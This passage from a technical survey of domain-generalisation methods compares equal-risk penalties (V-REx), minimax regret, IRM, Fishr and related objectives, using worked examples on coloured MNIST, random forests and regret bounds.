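$$a\sigma_1^2+b(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_Y^2).$$

If only the target's noise varies, equal covariances require $b=0$, so the penalty gives the causal predictor, whereas V-REx gives the anti-causal one. The effect's noise does not appear in the formula, so if only that noise varies, every predictor has equal covariances and the method reduces to ERM. V-REx finds the causal predictor in this case. Choosing between the two penalties therefore requires knowing whether the target's noise or the effect's noise varies.

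### Minimising the largest excess risk

A more direct way to discount noise is to compare each domain's risk with the lowest risk achievable there:

$$\min_f\;\max_e\;\Big[R_e(f)-\min_g R_e(g)\Big].$$

Osama, Zachariah and Stoica (2022), in *Robust Learning in Heterogeneous Contexts*, credit this idea to the statistician Leonard Savage. They point out that minimising the largest risk can fix attention on a domain where errors are frequent whatever the model does, at the expense of domains where a better model would help. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give the objective its current name, minimax regret optimisation. (The regret here is excess risk on one distribution, unlike the cumulative regret of repeated games.)

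Their Proposition 1 shows how far the objective can differ from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) of the ordinary risk. The task is to estimate the mean of two distributions under squared error. The first always gives 0.1. The second gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5 and its irreducible risk is 0.25. The only estimates allowed are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Estimate | Risk on first | Risk on second | Excess risk on first | Excess risk on second |
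|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

DRO selects 0.6, because its largest risk is 0.26 instead of 0.29. That choice lowers the risk by 0.03 on the noisy distribution and raises it by 0.21 on the clean one. Minimax regret optimisation selects 0.3, with a largest excess risk of 0.03. V-REx also selects 0.6 when $\beta$ is above about 11.5, because the risks of 0.6 on the two distributions are almost equal.

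Montasser, Shao and Abbe use the same objective in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (2024) for domains created by transforming the inputs, such as by rotating images. They recommend it when the amount of noise differs between transformations.

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example against their own method. Three predictors have the following risks on two distributions, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number.

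| Predictor | Risk on first | Risk on second | Largest risk | Largest excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| f₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f₃ | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 | 0.5 + ε | 0.5 + ε |

Minimax regret optimisation selects $f_2$, which is better than $f_3$ by $\varepsilon$ on the first distribution but worse by 0.5 on the second. DRO selects $f_3$, which is arguably the right choice. Minimax regret optimisation selects $f_2$ because $f_1$ has a perfect score on the first distribution, which makes the excess risks of $f_2$ and $f_3$ there large. Agarwal and Zhang note that this can happen when the best predictors for different domains differ greatly, perhaps because of overfitting.

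Removing $f_1$ from the list makes minimax regret optimisation select $f_3$ instead of $f_2$. The lowest achievable risk on the first distribution becomes 0.5, so the largest excess risk becomes 0.5 for $f_2$ and $\varepsilon$ for $f_3$. The choice between $f_2$ and $f_3$ therefore depends on whether the list includes $f_1$, which neither method would select.

Excess risk has a more serious limitation when the goal is to remove spurious features. The lowest achievable risk in a domain already reflects whatever a spurious feature contributes to prediction there, so subtracting it removes the evidence against the feature along with the noise. In coloured MNIST, the colour rule has the lowest achievable error in both training domains, so its excess error is zero in each, while the shape rule's excess errors are 5 and 15 points. Minimising the largest excess risk therefore selects the colour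 rule, and so would penalising differences in excess risk.

Removing only the noise means subtracting the risk of the causal predictor. Eastwood and colleagues use that baseline in a proof that assumes the target's noise is the same in every domain. The baseline is then a constant, so minimising risk is the same as minimising excess risk. With unequal noise the baseline would matter, but calculating it would require the causal predictor that the method is supposed to find.

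### Squared error, negative reward and regret

Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, compare three quantities whose maximum over the training domains a method might minimise:

- **Squared error:** $\mathbb{E}_e[(Y-f(X))^2]$.
- **Negative reward:** $\mathbb{E}_e[(Y-f(X))^2]-\mathbb{E}_e[Y^2]$.
- **Regret:** $\mathbb{E}_e[(Y-f(X))^2]-\min_g\mathbb{E}_e[(Y-g(X))^2]$.

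Negative reward measures how much a predictor improves on always predicting zero. If the target has mean zero in every domain, negative reward is the same adjustment that failed for Krueger and colleagues.

Suppose that in domain $e$ the target equals $f_e(X)$ plus noise of variance $\sigma_e^2$, and that the models can represent each $f_e$. The three quantities are then

$$\mathbb{E}_e[(f_e-f)^2]+\sigma_e^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}_e[(f_e-f)^2]-\mathbb{E}_e[f_e^2],\qquad \mathbb{E}_e[(f_e-f)^2].$$

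Of squared error, negative reward and regret, only squared error depends on the noise. Negative reward removes the noise but favours domains with a weak signal, because it subtracts less from them. Regret measures only the distance between the prediction and the domain's own function.

The two distributions from Proposition 1 show how much this matters if the estimate can be any number. Their means are 0.1 and 0.5, and only the second is noisy.

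| What the method does | Estimate | Excess risk on first | Excess risk on second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises the largest negative reward | 0.10 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Minimises the largest regret | 0.30 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Minimises the largest squared error | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Makes the squared errors equal | 0.61 | 0.263 | 0.013 |

Minimising the largest squared error gives the noisy distribution's mean, regardless of the clean one. Making the squared errors equal gives an estimate outside the range of the two means. This estimate is further from both means than 0.5 is, so its squared error is larger on both distributions.

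Freni and colleagues prove when the noisiest domain takes over in this way. Let $e^*$ be that domain, and suppose that the inputs have the same distribution everywhere. If

$$\sigma_{e^*}^2\;\ge\;\sigma_e^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(f_e(X)-f_{e^*}(X))^2\big]$$

for every other domain $e$, then minimising the largest squared error means learning $f_{e^*}$. In the example, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.16. The takeover does no harm if all domains share one function, as the two clinics did. It is harmful when the functions differ, because the method then ignores every domain but the noisiest.

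The algorithm adapts random forests, which average many decision trees. Each tree divides the possible inputs into regions and predicts a constant in each. The main version grows the trees as usual and then recalculates the constants to minimise the largest risk across the domains. Replacing squared error with negative reward or regret only subtracts one fixed number per domain from the risk, so the same optimiser works for all three measures.

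In a simulation with three domains, an ordinary forest's largest squared error in any domain was 24.9. Recalculating the constants reduced it to 16.8, close to the theoretical minimum of 16.6, but raised the squared error on the pooled data from 12.8 to 13.7. When all the domains had the same distribution, the method did about as well as an ordinary forest. Every domain had the same amount of noise, so these simulations show that minimising the largest risk works with forests but do not test the advantage of using regret.

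Freni and colleagues also predicted house prices in California from 1990 census data, treating counties as domains. They divided the 25 largest counties into five groups, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth.

| Held-out group | Ordinary forest | Forest minimising the largest squared error | Group DRO with a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.351 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.919 |
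| III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 1.005 |
| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 1.366 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.768 |

The figures are the largest squared errors over the five held-out counties. The new forest improved on the ordinary one in four groups and in 126 of 200 further tests on randomly chosen counties, so minimising the largest squared error can help on real data even though the objective is sensitive to noise. In group II, the new forest's largest error was 24% higher. The counties in that group are comparatively easy to predict, and Freni and colleagues suggest that such counties have little influence on the objective. Group DRO has the same aim, but with a neural network it did worse than the ordinary forest in every group, so the kind of model mattered more here than the objective.

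### Estimating the lowest achievable risk

Nobody knows $R_e^*$ in advance. The usual estimate, which both Agarwal and Zhang and Osama and colleagues use, takes three steps:

1. Fit a separate model to each domain's data.
2. Record that model's average loss on the same data, $\hat R_e^*$.
3. Train the shared model to minimise the largest value of $\hat R_e(f)-\hat R_e^*$.

With little data, the separate model fits some of the noise, so $\hat R_e^*$ is too low. In linear regression with $d$ coefficients, $n_e$ examples and noise variance $\sigma_e^2$, the fitted model's average loss on those examples is about $\sigma_e^2(1-d/n_e)$. If two domains both have noise variance 1 and the model has ten coefficients, $\hat R_e^*$ is about 0.99 with 1,000 examples and 0.5 with 20. A shared model whose only error comes from the noise then appears to have an excess risk of 0.01 in the large domain and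 0.5 in the small one. Training would focus most on the small domain, even though the shared model cannot be improved there.

A large neural network that memorises each domain's examples gives a noise estimate close to zero in every domain, so subtracting it changes nothing and the objective is again the largest training risk. Measuring the separate model's loss on fresh examples instead makes the estimate too high, because a model fitted to few examples does worse than the best possible model. The estimate then counts real excess risk as noise.

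Agarwal and Zhang bound the total effect of such errors. Suppose no test distribution makes any example more than $B$ times as likely as in the training data. With $n$ training examples, the largest excess risk of the learned model exceeds the best possible value by at most a multiple of $B/\sqrt n$. For a domain that supplies 1% of the data, $B$ can be 100, so with 10,000 examples $B/\sqrt n$ is 1 and the bound is almost uninformative. For squared error and a convex set of models, the bound improves to a multiple of $B/n$, which is 0.01 here. They also show that the largest ordinary risk cannot in general converge faster than $1/\sqrt n$, so subtracting the achievable risk can make learning more reliable as well as less sensitive to noise.

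To deal with scarce data, Osama and colleagues minimise the worst excess risk over all mixes of domains that are plausible, at a chosen confidence level, given the observed mix. They tested their method on a shop deciding how much stock to hold under ten kinds of conditions. One kind supplied 70% of the 400 examples and each of the others about 13. In the worst conditions, the excess risk was about 60, compared with 80 for minimising the largest risk and 105 for ERM. When the test mix resembled the training mix, their method did slightly worse than the others, at 28 compared with 25 and 23. As data accumulate, the set of plausible mixes shrinks and the method approaches ERM. It therefore protects against uncertainty about a stable mix of known domains, but not against a lasting change in the mix or a new domain.

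When the chosen models are too restricted to fit a domain, subtracting the lowest achievable risk hides the underfitting, and more data cannot fix this. Suppose that at one clinic the target is exactly $X^2$, where $X$ has a standard normal distribution. There is no noise, but the best straight line is the constant 1, which has a risk of 2. A method restricted to straight lines subtracts this 2 as the lowest achievable risk, so the clinic appears to need no improvement. Krueger and colleagues concede that REx does not distinguish underfitting from noise and can make predictions equally bad everywhere. Subtracting the achievable risk does not distinguish them either, but it has the opposite effect, because it ignores every error that the chosen models cannot avoid.

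## Equal risk compared with other kinds of invariance

Some methods equalise quantities other than risk across domains, such as the distribution of features, the classifier that works best on those features, the whole distribution of losses, or the variance of the gradients. A model that relies on a stable relationship may meet several of these requirements at once, but each can conflict with equal risk. A penalty on the variance of losses within a single dataset resembles V-REx even more closely, but has a different purpose.

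### Variance between examples

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, consider ordinary learning, where the training and test data come from the same distribution. If $\hat R$ is the average loss on $n$ examples and $\hat V$ is the variance of those $n$ losses, their method minimises

$$\hat R+\lambda\sqrt{\hat V/n}.$$

The method penalises variance because an average of widely spread losses is a poor estimate of the true risk. Suppose one predictor has a loss of 0.5 on every example, while another has a loss of either 0 or 1 on each example and a true risk of 0.51. On 100 examples, the second has the lower average nearly four times in ten, and ERM then selects it. The variance penalty favours the first. In some situations, the excess risk is of order $1/n$ with the penalty and $1/\sqrt n$ with ERM.

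The penalised objective is generally not convex, which makes it hard to minimise. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, replace it with a convex one, the largest weighted average loss over near-equal weightings of the examples. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument that links RVP to a ball of domain weights, this is roughly the average loss plus a multiple of the losses' standard deviation. Their method had better test performance than ERM on several classification problems.

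With domains of equal size, the variance of all the losses splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\ell)=\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m}\operatorname{Var}_e(\ell)+\operatorname{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m).$$

V-REx penalises only the second part, the variance between domains, which is often tiny. If a wrong answer in coloured MNIST has a loss of 1, the colour rule's losses have a variance of 0.1275, of which only 0.0025 is between domains. The shape rule's losses have a variance of 0.1875, none of it between domains. A penalty on the total variance therefore favours the colour rule at every strength, whereas V-REx favours the shape rule once $\beta$ exceeds 80.

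### Matching the features

Feature matching tries to make a representation $h(X)$ have the same distribution in every domain. For two domains A and B, the simplest penalty compares the averages, and a method called CORAL compares the covariance matrices:

$$\lVert\mathbb{E}_A[h]-\mathbb{E}_B[h]\rVert^2,\qquad \lVert\operatorname{Cov}_A(h)-\operatorname{Cov}_B(h)\rVert_F^2 .$$

Neither formula contains the target label. About half the images in each training domain of coloured MNIST are red, so a representation that consists only of colour has the same distribution in both domains and incurs no penalty. V-REx does penalise a rule that predicts from colour, because its error rate is 20% in one domain and 10% in the other.

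A classifier can also have equal risks in every domain and still be penalised by feature matching. Suppose that 10% of the scans at one hospital show a tumour and 30% at another. A perfect classifier makes no errors at either hospital, so its risks are equal. But any representation that separates tumours from healthy tissue must have different distributions at the two hospitals, so feature matching penalises it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* makes this objection to a popular adversarial form of feature matching, which forces the overall mix of predictions to be the same in every domain.

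### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM splits the model into a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that acts on it. Arjovsky and colleagues define it as the problem

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e.$$

The same classifier must be the best one available in each domain. Under squared error or log loss, this means the average target for a given value of the representation, $\mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid\Phi]$, is the same in every domain. The constraint does not compare the size of the risk across domains.

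Each constraint in IRM contains its own minimisation problem, which makes the method impractical for large networks. Arjovsky and colleagues found that penalising the distance between $w$ and each domain's best classifier instead fails even in a linear example. If the representation multiplies a spurious feature by a small number $c$, the best classifier compensates with a large weight. The penalty therefore grows as $c$ approaches zero and disappears only when $c$ is exactly zero.

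Their practical version, IRMv1, treats the whole model as the representation $f$ and uses a single number $w$, fixed at 1, as the classifier:

$$\sum_e\left[R_e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

If the derivative is not zero, scaling the model's outputs up or down would lower the risk in that domain, so $f$ is not optimal there. For squared error, the derivative is $2\,\mathbb{E}_e[f(f-Y)]$.

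Scaling turned out to be a weak test. Kamath and colleagues showed in 2021 that IRMv1 can accept a predictor that uses a spurious feature. Suppose that coloured MNIST flipped only 10% of the labels instead of 25%, and code shape, colour and label as −1 or 1. The predictor

$$0.625\times\text{shape}+0.331\times\text{colour}$$

then has no IRMv1 penalty in either training domain. Its squared-error risks there are 0.30 and 0.24, below the 0.36 of the best predictor that uses only shape, so IRMv1 ranks it higher at every $\lambda$. Its risk in the test domain is 0.76. V-REx penalises this predictor because its training risks differ, and with a strong enough penalty it ranks the shape predictor higher. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, also cite a result by Rosenfeld and colleagues that IRM does not provably work with non-linear data.

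Yoshida and Slavakis identify a further weakness of IRMv1, which is that a model that reaches low training risks through a spurious feature also has a small penalty. If the training risks add up to at most $\delta$, the penalty in each domain is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how fast the derivative changes with $w$. V-REx has the same weakness, since the variance of non-negative risks that add up to $\delta$ is at most $\delta^2/4$.

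### Covariate shift and unequal noise

Under pure covariate shift, a representation that keeps the whole input satisfies IRM's constraint, so the constraint rules out nothing useful and IRM should do no better than ERM. Risks, by contrast, are averages over the inputs, so they change when the mix of inputs changes.

For example, suppose that a classifier is wrong on 5% of sharp scans and 20% of blurred ones. If blurred scans make up 20% of the data at one hospital and 60% at another, its error rates at the two hospitals are 8% and 14%. If no other classifier does better at either hospital, this one satisfies IRM's criterion. V-REx penalises the gap of 6 percentage points, which disappears only if the error rates on sharp and blurred scans become equal. The penalty helps if the model could learn to classify blurred scans better, but not if the blur has destroyed the information needed to do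 so.

IRM does not require the risk to be equal across domains, which is an advantage when the amount of noise differs between them. The first example in Arjovsky and colleagues has the same equations as the example of dust exposure ($X_1$), lung damage ($Y$) and breathlessness ($X_2$). The noise in the cause and the noise in the target both have variance 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other, while the noise in the effect always has variance 1.

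| Input used alone | Best coefficient, domain 1 | Best coefficient, domain 2 | Risks when the coefficient is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause: X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| Effect: X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 1 and 1 |

IRM accepts the cause and rejects the effect, because only the cause has the same best coefficient in both domains. Equal risk does the opposite. A predictor that relies on the effect has much lower training risks but fails badly in a domain where something else determines $X_2$. The best coefficients for the effect differ only slightly between the training domains, so IRMv1 needs a strong penalty to reject it.

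IRM still fails when the average target differs between domains. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, consider hospitals with different diagnostic criteria, so that the same signs of disease lead to different diagnoses. In general, no representation then satisfies IRM's condition, and the best predictor need not have equal risks either. Their model gives each domain a random offset, estimates how much the offsets vary, and averages over them when predicting for a new domain. They aim for low average risk over new domains rather than protection against the worst one.

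### Coloured MNIST with covariate shift

Krueger and colleagues compared IRM and V-REx on three variants of coloured MNIST. In each, the training domains still differ in how colour relates to label, but they also differ in their mix of inputs. A number $p$ controls the difference in inputs, which is greatest at $p=0$, where the training domains have no inputs in common.

- **Class imbalance** varies the share of digits from 0 to 4. This also changes how common each label is.
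- **Digit imbalance** removes the digits 0 and 5 and varies the combined share of 1, 2, 6 and 7. The mix of shapes changes within each class.
- **Colour imbalance** uses two versions of red and two of green, and varies how often each version appears.

With the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM, V-REx did significantly better than IRM on all three variants. To check that the choice of settings did not explain this gap, Krueger and colleagues drew 340 random combinations for each value of $p$, varying the network width, learning rate, weight decay, training length, and the strength and timing of the penalty. The table shows the share of combinations that beat chance (50% accuracy) at three levels of strong imbalance.

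| Variant | p | V-REx | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | 0.1 | 4.4% | 0% |
| Digit imbalance | 0.1 | 23.7% | 0% |
| Colour imbalance | 0.2 | 2.0% | 0% |

V-REx can therefore handle some combined shifts on which IRM failed, but not reliably. With colour imbalance, only about 7 of the 340 combinations worked, and someone without test data would not know which ones. For $p$ above 0.5, more combinations worked for IRM than for V-REx. In that range, V-REx more often than IRM produced models that did better at test than in training. Krueger and colleagues did not count these as successes, because such a model has usually learned to answer the opposite of what the colour suggests.

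### Matching the whole distribution of losses

Two domains can have the same risk but very different losses. In one, every example might have a loss of 0.5, while in the other half the examples have a loss of 0 and half a loss of 1. V-REx treats these domains as alike. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching*, penalise the difference. If $T_e$ is the distribution of losses in domain $e$ and $T$ is the distribution in all the domains together, their objective is

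$$\frac1m\sum_e R_e+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_e\operatorname{MMD}^2(T_e,T).$$

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between distributions that can be estimated from samples. With the kernel they use, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Each loss is a single number, so this comparison avoids having to estimate distributions of features with hundreds of dimensions. To save computation, they also propose a version that compares only the highest-risk domain with the pooled data, and they report that this version generalises better than the full penalty.

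Requiring identical loss distributions is stricter than requiring equal risk, because identical distributions have identical averages, and it can rule out predictors that equal risk allows. In the example of dust exposure, lung damage and breathlessness, the badly wrong predictor $X_1+X_2$ has a risk of 2 both without intervention and with breathlessness set to 1. But if the noise is normally distributed, the variance of its squared errors is 8 in the first case and 6 in the second. Matching the loss distributions would therefore penalise this predictor. Similarly, invariant causal prediction would reject it because that method compares whole error distributions.

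Requiring equal loss distributions across domains is stricter than requiring equal average loss, and it can exclude a good predictor. If two hospitals have the same average noise but one has a few very noisy cases, even the best predictor has different loss distributions at the two hospitals. When the loss is always 0 or 1, its average determines the whole distribution, so the two requirements are the same.

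### Matching the variance of gradients

Each training example has its own gradient, which shows how its loss would change with each weight of the network. Ramé and colleagues match the variance of these gradients across domains. Let $v_e$ be the list of variances in domain $e$, with one entry for each weight, and $\bar v$ the average of these lists. Their method, Fishr, adds the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\lVert v_e-\bar v\rVert^2 .$$

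To reduce the cost, they usually compute it only for the weights of the final classifier.

This penalty is closely related to V-REx. Under log loss, the gradient with respect to the classifier's constant term is the prediction error (the predicted probability minus the target). The average of its square over a domain is that domain's mean squared error. When training has brought the average gradient close to zero in each domain, the gradient's variance is close to this mean squared error, so matching the variances across domains approximately matches the squared-error risks. For any other classifier weight, the gradient is the prediction error multiplied by a feature, so Ramé and colleagues describe Fishr as a version of V-REx that adapts to the features.

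Fishr also compares how sharply the risks curve around the trained weights, because the variance of the gradients approximates this curvature. Suppose that a model has the same risk in domains A and B, but that the risk in B curves ten times as sharply in one direction. A change in the weights that raises the risk in A by 0.01 then raises it in B by 0.1. A score of such inconsistency, in simplified form, is

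$$|R_B-R_A|+\varepsilon\max_i\frac{\lambda_i^B}{\lambda_i^A},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the change allowed in the risk of A and $\lambda_i^e$ is the curvature in direction $i$. V-REx reduces only the first term, while Fishr is meant to reduce both.

Curvature can differ between domains for harmless reasons. Let $Y=X+N$, where the noise $N$ has variance 1 in both domains and $X$ has variance 1 in A and 10 in B. The correct predictor, $X$, has a squared-error risk of 1 in both domains, so V-REx does not penalise it. Fishr does penalise it, because the variance of the gradient for its coefficient is 4 in A and 40 in B. If $X$ is normally distributed, the Fishr penalty is still smallest at the correct coefficient, so the disagreement is harmless here.

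### How the methods suppress a shortcut

These penalties also differ in how a model's reliance on a spurious feature, or shortcut, changes as the penalty gets stronger. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) analyses this using Lev Landau's theory of phase transitions from physics. To explain how a material becomes magnetic, the theory expands the material's energy in powers of its magnetisation, near the point where the magnetisation is zero. In the paper's analysis, the training objective takes the place of the energy, and the model's reliance on the shortcut takes the place of the magnetisation.

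Their simplest model multiplies the shortcut $X$ by two weights in succession, so its reliance on the shortcut is $\beta=w\theta$. (This $\beta$ is not the penalty strength in V-REx.) With half the squared error as the loss, the risk in domain $e$ is

$$R_e=L_e-c_e\beta+\tfrac12 q_e\beta^2,$$

where $c_e=\mathbb{E}_e[XY]$ is the usefulness of the shortcut, $q_e=\mathbb{E}_e[X^2]$, and $L_e$ is the risk of the null predictor, which always outputs zero. Weight decay adds $\tfrac{\mu}{2}(w^2+\theta^2)$.

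When the weights are small, the benefit of the shortcut is proportional to $w\theta$, a product of two weights. Matching the average of the feature $wX$ adds a penalty proportional to $w^2$, which is also a product of two weights. A strong enough penalty therefore outweighs the benefit however small the weights are, and the shortcut disappears at a finite strength. The V-REx penalty is different. If the null risks $L_e$ are equal, its leading term is

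$$\operatorname{Var}(c_e)\,\beta^2=\operatorname{Var}(c_e)\,w^2\theta^2,$$

a product of four weights. It fades faster than the benefit as the weights shrink, so a model that would use the shortcut under ERM keeps some reliance on it at every finite strength.

For a model with an explicit penalty of each kind, Wang, He and Cui derive the exact reliance after training:

$$|\beta|=\frac{\max\big(0,\;|a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}.$$

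Here $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ are the strengths of the second-order and fourth-order penalties, $a$ is the average usefulness of the shortcut, $\gamma$ measures how much the shortcut varies between domains, and $m$ is the curvature of the ordinary loss (not the number of domains). The first penalty lowers the numerator until it reaches zero, while the second only increases the denominator. The table uses values from one of their test models: $a=0.5$, $m=2.25$, $\gamma=1$ and $\mu=0.2$.

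| Penalty strength | Reliance, second-order penalty only | Reliance, fourth-order penalty only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

Fishr's penalty also starts with a fourth-order term, so the theory predicts that reliance on the shortcut shrinks gradually. IRMv1's penalty starts with a fourth-order term too, but its next terms have opposite signs, so reliance may fall unevenly or drop suddenly. Group DRO adds no penalty and only reweights the domains. If the shortcut is useful even in the worst domain, some reliance remains however quickly the weights adapt. For example, with $c_e$ of 0.6 and 0.8, $q_e=1$ and $\mu=0.2$, reliance is 0.5 under ERM and levels off at 0.4 under group DRO.

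Wang, He and Cui do not analyse RVP, but the same expansion suggests that it behaves differently from V-REx. Near zero, the standard deviation of the risks is proportional to $|\beta|$ instead of $\beta^2$, so RVP can remove the shortcut at a finite penalty strength.

### The condition on null risks

The result for V-REx depends on the null predictor having the same risk in every domain. Otherwise the variance contains another term,

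$$-2\operatorname{Cov}(L_e,c_e)\,\beta ,$$

which is of second order in the weights. If the shortcut is more useful in domains with a higher null risk, using it brings the risks closer together, and V-REx encourages it. If the shortcut is more useful where the null risk is lower, V-REx can remove it at a finite strength.

In binary classification with log loss, a null predictor that gives each label a probability of one half has a risk of 0.69 in every domain, so the condition holds. In regression, the condition fails whenever the mean squared value of the target differs between domains. When a model already uses stable features, the relevant risk is that of the model without the shortcut, which can differ between domains even in classification if some domains are noisier than others.

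### Tests of the theory

In models with a single feature, the predictions were very accurate. Each model began to learn the shortcut within 0.0000047 of the predicted point. Wang, He and Cui also tried to measure, in 52 settings, the strength at which second-order penalties remove the shortcut. They excluded 24 settings because too few points lay clearly above the background level, so this test covers only the cases with a clear transition.

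The main patterns also appeared in networks with one, two and three hidden layers, trained on artificial data with a stable feature, a shortcut and some irrelevant inputs. But with 256 examples per domain instead of 8,192, mean matching damaged the stable feature earlier, because its sample averages differed by chance across domains and the method penalised those differences too.

A harder test used MNIST digits with a bright marker in one corner. The marker predicted the label in four training domains, and the relation was reversed at test. As in coloured MNIST, a quarter of the labels were flipped. In one version, all four domains shared the same digit images and flipped labels, and differed only in the marker. In the other, each domain had its own images, matched for similarity.

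The table gives the marker's effect on the model's output, as a percentage of its effect under ERM. It also gives the test AUC, the probability that a random positive example receives a higher score than a random negative one. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect shape rule would reach 0.75. The penalty strengths differ between methods and versions.

| Method | Marker effect, same images | Test AUC, same images | Marker effect, different images | Test AUC, different images |
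|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 100% | 0.215 | 100% | 0.217 |
| V-REx | 0.6% | 0.735 | 8.8% | 0.545 |
| Fishr | 0.8% | 0.735 | 15.0% | 0.552 |

With the same images, the remainder that the theory predicts for V-REx and Fishr was too small to matter. Mean matching left a marker effect of 1.0%, slightly more than either, so the results do not show its predicted advantage. Mean matching could work here only because the marker was more common in some domains than in others. In coloured MNIST, each colour is equally common in both training domains, so the average of a colour feature would not differ between them and mean matching would have nothing to correct.

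With different images, V-REx and Fishr did little better than chance on the test domains. The models could still recognise the digits, since the AUC for the unflipped labels was 0.96 for V-REx and 0.97 for Fishr when the marker's influence was averaged out. But V-REx had also reduced the differences between the scores of different digits, so even a small marker effect could change the order of the scores. Increasing the Fishr penalty tenfold cut the marker effect to 1.3%, but the AUC for the unflipped labels fell to 0.91 and the test AUC did not improve. With Group DRO, the marker effect remained substantial at every setting tried with different images, in line with the predicted plateau.

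## What can be guaranteed for a new domain

The case for equal risks assumes that new domains will differ in the same ways as the training domains, so any guarantee depends on where new domains come from. One option is to assume that an adversary picks the new domain from a known set, such as the mixtures in group DRO or the extrapolations in MM-REx. Another is to assume that training and test domains are drawn at random from one population, such as hospitals chosen at random from a health service.

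The two assumptions can favour different predictors. Suppose that, in a version of coloured MNIST, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in 19 domains out of 20 and 10% of the time in the twentieth. A rule that predicts the label from colour has an error rate of 15% in the common domains and 90% in the rare one, or 18.75% on average. A rule that uses shape has an error rate of 25% in every domain. If an adversary picks the domain, the shape rule is safer, because the adversary would pick the rare one. If the domain is drawn at random, the colour rule is better 95% of the time and also has the lower average error.

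### A repeated game

Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse the adversary's choice as a game with many rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. The player chooses parameters $\theta_t$.
2. The adversary sees them and chooses weights $\lambda_{t,e}$ on the domains. The weights sum to 1.
3. The player incurs the loss $f_t(\theta_t)=\sum_e\lambda_{t,e}R_e(\theta_t)$.

The player can retrain after every round. Its cumulative regret after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single predictor in hindsight:

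$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\theta_t)-\min_\theta\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\theta).$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the player's average loss approaches that of the best fixed predictor, or falls below it.

A player can have low regret and still have a high loss on the newest domain. Suppose the player guesses a number under squared error, and the right answer is 0 in the first nine rounds and 1 in the tenth. ERM, which here minimises the total risk on all the domains seen so far, guesses 0 each time and has a loss of 1 in the tenth round. The best fixed guess in hindsight is 0.1, with a total loss of 0.9. ERM's regret is therefore only 0.1, despite its loss of 1 on the newest domain.

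When the adversary may use only mixtures, so that no weight is negative, ERM's regret grows like $\log T$. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a slower rate, even if it knows all the domains in advance. They assume that each domain's risk is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with at least some minimum curvature. Their lower bound is

$$\frac{g^2\sigma_{\min}}{16\,\sigma_{\max}^2}\,\log T,$$

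where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ limit the curvature and $g$ measures how much the domains disagree about the best parameters. If one predictor is optimal in every domain, $g$ is zero and the bound disappears. The number of domains does not appear in the formula.

### The game with negative weights

If weights can be negative, as in MM-REx, the adversary can keep the average regret from ever shrinking. The proof needs only two risks and a single parameter. With a lowest allowed weight of −1, they are

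$$R_1=\theta^2,\qquad R_2=\theta^4+\tfrac12\theta^2,\qquad 2R_1-R_2=\tfrac32\theta^2-\theta^4 .$$

Both risks are strongly convex, but the extrapolated combination $2R_1-R_2$ decreases when $\theta$ is large. The adversary responds to the player's choice as follows.

| Player's choice | Adversary plays | Player's loss | Loss of θ = 0 | Loss of θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ between −1 and 1 | 2R₁ − R₂ | At least 0 | 0 | −10 |
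| Any other θ | R₁ | At least 1 | 0 | 4 |

If the player chooses a $\theta$ outside the range in at least half of the rounds, its total loss is at least $T/2$, while $\theta=0$ would have had no loss. Otherwise, $\theta=2$ would have had a total loss below $-3T$, while the player's is at least 0. The average regret per round is therefore at least one half, whatever the player does.

The second case depends on a domain that could not exist. Rosenfeld and colleagues produce these two risks with a regression task that uses squared error. In that task, $2R_1-R_2$ gives one example a probability of 200% and two others probabilities of −33% and −67%. The squared error can then be −10, which is impossible on a real test domain. If the adversary had to choose real distributions, the result could be quite different. For instance, in linear regression with weight decay, the loss on each example is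 strongly convex, so the risk on every real distribution is too. With bounded data and parameters, ERM's regret would again grow only like $\log T$.

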